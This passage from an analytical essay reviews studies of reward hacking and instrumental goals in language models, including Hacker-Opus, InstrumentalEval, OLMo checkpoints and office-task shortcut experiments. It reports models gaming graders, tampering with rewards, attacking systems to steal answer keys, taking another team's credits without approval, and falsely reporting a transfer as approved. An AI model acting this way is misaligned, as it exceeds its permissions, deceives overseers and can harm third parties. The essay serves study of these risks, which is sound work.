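In the first row, one test accounts for about 11 of the 12.8 points. Compared with training in which the loopholes were closed, the increase is clear for Olmo 32B but less so for Olmo 7B, whose comparison model also drifted slightly towards misbehaviour. Part of the effect may not come from cheating, because reading the documents raised the average for two of the models before any reinforcement learning, though MacDiarmid and colleagues had found no such effect. When Golechha and colleagues accidentally combined the two versions, GPT-OSS 120B learned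 to cheat and then scored lower on misbehaviour. They picked most checkpoints by hand, just after cheating had peaked. Cheating on a simple reward can spread to other behaviour, but in these models it did so unevenly.

Even with the same reward function, what a model learns from using a loophole may depend on how the prompt describes it. If the prompt forbids the loophole, every point the model earns by cheating also rewards disobedience. In inoculation prompting, developers instead tell the model during training that the loophole is acceptable, so using it doesn't break a rule. Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, recommend inoculation prompting as one way to limit the consequences of hacks that developers fail to prevent.

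Their own experiment is the largest of this kind. At Anthropic, they trained a model the size of the company's Opus models on 80 production environments they knew to be hackable. They consider the resulting model, Hacker-Opus, a plausible picture of what ordinary training might produce if a developer made no serious effort to prevent reward hacking. In simulations, Hacker-Opus attacked outside computer systems to steal an answer key, even after describing those systems as real. It also tampered with its own reward function and, to satisfy a grader, gave advice on building bioweapons. The checkpoint it was trained from never carried out an unauthorised attack.

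Yet Hacker-Opus appeared aligned in tests that had no clear grader or no way to earn reward by misbehaving. Qi and colleagues found no evidence of self-preservation or of attempts to earn reward beyond the current episode (the task it was working on). In the behavioural selection model's terms, it looks more like a fitness-seeker with a very short horizon than like a schemer, although a schemer would try to leave no evidence. It also comes close to Turner's description of a counterexample to his view, because it tampered with its reward, but the researchers had deliberately trained it in environments that rewarded cheating.

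The Hugging Face attack of July 2026, a real incident, fits the same pattern. The agents' most common reason for joining was to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked so that they could trick it, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), which summarises an inquiry by Redwood Research and the evaluation organisation METR.

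Qi and colleagues tentatively conclude that reward hacking in training is a plausible risk factor for such incidents. Their comparison can't isolate the effect of reward hacking, because Hacker-Opus both learned to cheat and had much more reinforcement learning than its starting checkpoint. A second model with the same amount of training in sound environments would separate the two effects. Anthropic couldn't identify a single root cause when it assessed its own models' cybersecurity incidents. It had also had no warning of misbehaviour this severe from its audits before release, as one would expect if such models behave well whenever there is no score to gain.

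### Answers about power

*Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) examines whether reinforcement learning makes language models more likely to pursue instrumental goals. Its benchmark, InstrumentalEval, has 76 tasks on topics such as a model evading shutdown, copying itself and hiding unwanted behaviour. In one task, the model helps organise a climate conference that influential sceptics plan to attend. The prompt asks for the model's plans, including any steps that people might not immediately notice.

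In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) followed one open model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, through its training. Comparing finished models can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because they usually differ in size, data and much else. The model first learned to imitate example answers, then to prefer the better of two answers. The last stage was reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards in areas such as mathematics and coding. At each of 16 checkpoints, another language model judged whether the answers to the 76 tasks showed instrumental reasoning, and a second judge scored the same answers as a check.

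| Checkpoint | Answers judged instrumental | Rate | Agreement between judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| After imitation | 19 of 76 | 25.0% | 75% |
| After preference training | 29 of 76 | 38.2% | 64% |
| Step 200 of verifiable rewards | 35 of 76 | 46.1% | 55% |
| Final model | 9 of 76 | 11.8% | 88% |

Most of the early rise that Alparslan and colleagues describe came before training on verifiable rewards. They measure the rise from the model after imitation, but training on verifiable rewards started from the model after preference training, which already gave 29 instrumental answers. The count then moved between 26 and 35 without a clear direction until step 450, after which it fell, so the peak at step 200 may be partly chance. The judges also agreed least at step 200. If one judge calls 46% of the answers instrumental, a second judge who labels answers at random will agree with it between 46%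 and 54% of the time, so agreement of 55% is hardly better than chance.

The evidence for the fall is stronger. Between the first row and the last, 16 answers changed category, 13 of them from instrumental to not instrumental. If changes in both directions were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about 2% of the time. The rate also fell in a 32-billion-parameter version of the model, from 35.5% after imitation to 22.4% at the end. The researchers found that the harmful tone of some prompts did not explain the decline in the smaller model, at least not in a simple linear way.

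One possible explanation is that correct answers in mathematics and coding rarely require acquiring resources or deceiving anyone, so the reward does little to reinforce either behaviour. Another is that the model still has the same tendencies but expresses them less. A third is that the test cut every answer off at 1,024 tokens. If the later checkpoints reasoned at greater length, the limit would have removed more of their reasoning, which alone could have lowered the rate.

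These results are consistent with those for Hacker-Opus. In InstrumentalEval, a model describes plans in imagined situations, where no reward depends on the answer, and Hacker-Opus also seemed aligned in such situations.

### Shortcuts in working environments

In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) tested how ten models act on seven office-like tasks in a simulated computer system. Each task has an official procedure and a shortcut, such as taking computing credits from another team without the required approval. Some shortcuts amount to acquiring resources or resisting shutdown, while others, such as leaving hidden notes for later sessions, are only related to these behaviors. Each model did every task in eight variants, three times per variant, for a total of 1,680 runs. A program checked the state of the system to determine whether the model had taken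 the shortcut, and the researchers corrected two cases by hand.

The models took the shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1%. Each variant in the table had 210 runs.

| Variant | Runs with the shortcut |
|---|---|
| Forbidden, official procedure works | 4 |
| Same, but success is critical | 4 |
| Rule is vague | 14 |
| Permitted and useful | 17 |
| Permitted but useless | 1 |
| Forbidden, official procedure blocked | 37 |

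In the last variant, the models were in the same position as the coding agent that can't pass its tests honestly, and they took the shortcut much more often. When the shortcut was permitted, they also took it more often if it was useful (17 cases) than if it wasn't (1 case). Both comparisons suggest that the models took shortcuts partly because the shortcuts served the task. In 74 of the 83 cases that a separate audit confirmed, the model had tried the official procedure first.

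An agent that cared only about finishing the task would take the shortcut whenever it could find it and had no other way to finish. But when the official procedure was blocked, the models avoided the shortcut in 173 of 210 runs. In one task, GLM-5.1 moved 500 credits from another team's budget, while GPT-5.5, facing the same shortage, reported it and left the task unfinished. In a follow-up, two Gemini models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs when the official procedure was blocked. A reminder of the policy reduced this to 4 of 18, and so did an approved way to report being stuck.

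The same two Gemini models accounted for 57 of the 86 cases, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 had none. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues did not compare training methods, so the experiment doesn't show whether simple rewards caused the difference. They found no direct evidence of coherent planning against users' interests. Some final reports were false, but that doesn't prove an intention to deceive. In one, a Gemini model described an unauthorised transfer as approved by the finance department.

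### Systematic errors and random ones

The premise that a trained agent competently pursues a goal could also fail because the agent is too erratic to pursue anything for long. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) explore this possibility in *The Hot Mess of AI*. They ask a model the same question at least 30 times and divide its error into a systematic part, the bias, and a random part, the variance. The "error-incoherence" is the random share:

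$$\text{error-incoherence} = \frac{\text{variance}}{\text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}}.$$

For code, the error is the squared difference between a program's test results and a perfect score. If a model passes a given test with probability $p$, its average result is $1-p$ below a perfect score, so the squared bias is $(1-p)^2$. The variance is $p(1-p)$, and the two add up to an error of $1-p$.

Suppose one model always passes one of two tests and always fails the other, while a second model passes each test half the time. Both pass half the tests on average. The first model has an error-incoherence of 0 because it always fails in the same way. The second has an error-incoherence of 0.5 because half of its error is random.

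Hägele and colleagues tested models including Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. When the models reasoned longer or took more actions, a larger share of their error was random. Longer questions also tend to be harder, so the researchers compared long and short responses to the same question, and the long ones were again less consistent. This doesn't establish that length causes inconsistency, since a mistake may itself lead a model to take more steps. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* objects more generally that the experiments don't rule out conclusions other than the paper's.

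In the Qwen3 family, larger models' errors were more consistent on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest, though the second trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues conclude that the failures of more capable AI may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. They add that this makes work on reward hacking and badly specified goals relatively more important.

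The writer RobertM objected in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* that in most of the experiments, consistency stayed the same or increased with size. He also pointed out that bias can come from inability as well as from a wrong goal. The first model in the example may fail the second test every time because the test is too hard. And a model that hardly ever errs can have an error-incoherence close to 1 if its errors are random, so the score is a poor measure of how well it pursues its goals the rest of the time. In a reply on the same page, apparently one of the paper's authors conceded that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and that some of the writing overstated the implications for alignment.

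The measure has two further gaps when applied to the argument about simple rewards. Its target is passing the tests, so a program that cheats to pass every test has zero error. It also compares separate runs, whereas the argument is about what an agent does within a run. Suppose an agent takes another team's credits in 17 runs out of 100, and the designers want it never to do so. The squared bias is $0.17^2 \approx 0.03$ and the variance is $0.17 \times 0.83 \approx 0.14$, so 83% of the error counts as random. But in each of those 17 runs, the agent may have read the policy, tried the official procedure and then chosen to take the credits because that would finish the task.

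### Understanding a goal and acting on it

Thorstad offers a different reason to doubt that crude objectives lead to disaster. He accepts that rewards could be badly wrong if designers had to write every goal into an agent as a bare formula, as in Russell's story of the cancer cure. But he argues that a language model understands instructions and ordinary morality, so it need not take such a goal literally. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, by then far from the best model, what it would do as a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. It listed sensible strategies, and when he suggested infecting everyone with tumours, it refused and explained why that would be wrong. He adds that any current language model can explain why it would be a mistake to collect keys and ignore chests, as the agent in the earlier example did.

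These examples show that a model can interpret an instruction sensibly when someone asks about it, but they are much weaker evidence of what it will do when a score depends on its actions. Højmark and colleagues describe a case where the two differ, from a late checkpoint of a capability-focused model. A user asks for a random odd number, and a stray block of data next to the request indicates that a grader rewards even ones. The model understands that the user wants an odd number, but it concludes that it should output an even one and answers 4.

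Larger cases have the same structure. Hacker-Opus described its targets as real and attacked them anyway. In 69 of the 83 confirmed cases in *Instrumental Choices*, the models opened the relevant policy, or another document that stated the limits, before taking the shortcut, although the audit didn't test whether they understood it. Golechha and colleagues asked the models in plain English, in the prompt, not to use the loopholes, but the models still learned to use them during training.

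Thorstad's cancer example is also an instruction in a prompt, which the model reads and interprets. A training reward instead strengthens whatever behavior scored well, no matter how well the model understands what its designers meant. Understanding the designers better may even help the model predict which forms of cheating they have failed to check for.

Thorstad's argument keeps some of its force, though. The models in *Instrumental Choices* could understand a policy, so a one-line reminder prevented most of the shortcuts. A reminder would do nothing for an agent that can't read. Hacker-Opus behaved well where no grader was in view, so its training had not erased what it knew about good conduct. Thorstad mainly argues that no known case of a wrongly learned goal comes close to the kind that would make an agent disempower humanity. The 2026 cases are much more serious than an agent that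 hoards keys, but the models in them were trying to get a score on a task, and none of these studies found a model seeking lasting control over people.

### Testing the theorems themselves

The experiments bear most directly on the premise that training yields an agent that competently pursues the proxy or some other goal. Hacker-Opus and the late o3 checkpoints show that training language models with ordinary rewards for task success can have this result. The extent varies between models, and the gains from random rewards show that a reward can also improve a model without becoming its goal.

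The next premise, that most objectives would lead a competent agent to seek power, is harder to test. Researchers would have to train the same model many times, each time reassigning the same reward values to different outcomes, and count how many of the resulting agents sought power. The studies described here vary the loopholes, the model's beliefs about its grader, the stage of training or the rules of the task, but none reassigns the reward values. They can show that particular rewards, of a kind developers use, lead to harmful means under particular conditions. This is more useful to a developer than a result about most reassignments of a reward, but it is evidence about a different claim. *Instrumental Choices* comes closest to testing the mechanism behind the theorems, because it varies whether a shortcut is useful without changing whether it is permitted.

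None of the studies reaches full optimisation either. OLMo's intermediate checkpoints run only to step 1,375, and nobody knows how close any of these models comes to the best possible policy for its reward. The theorem about omitted attributes also doesn't cover rewards for passing tests. In a simulation, an agent can do only as much damage as the simulated systems allow. Researchers also can't reliably extrapolate from the trends they observe. Someone who had tested OLMo only up to step 200 would have expected more instrumental answers from the final model, which gave the fewest of all.

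The power-seeking theorems that concern average reward also assume that the agent values reward in the distant future. As far as Qi and colleagues could tell, Hacker-Opus pursued its score in the current episode. Control that lasts beyond the episode would not raise that score, which would explain why Hacker-Opus attacked systems that held an answer key but showed no sign of trying to preserve itself. If developers make episodes last for days or weeks, staying switched on and keeping access to resources could help the same agent raise its score.
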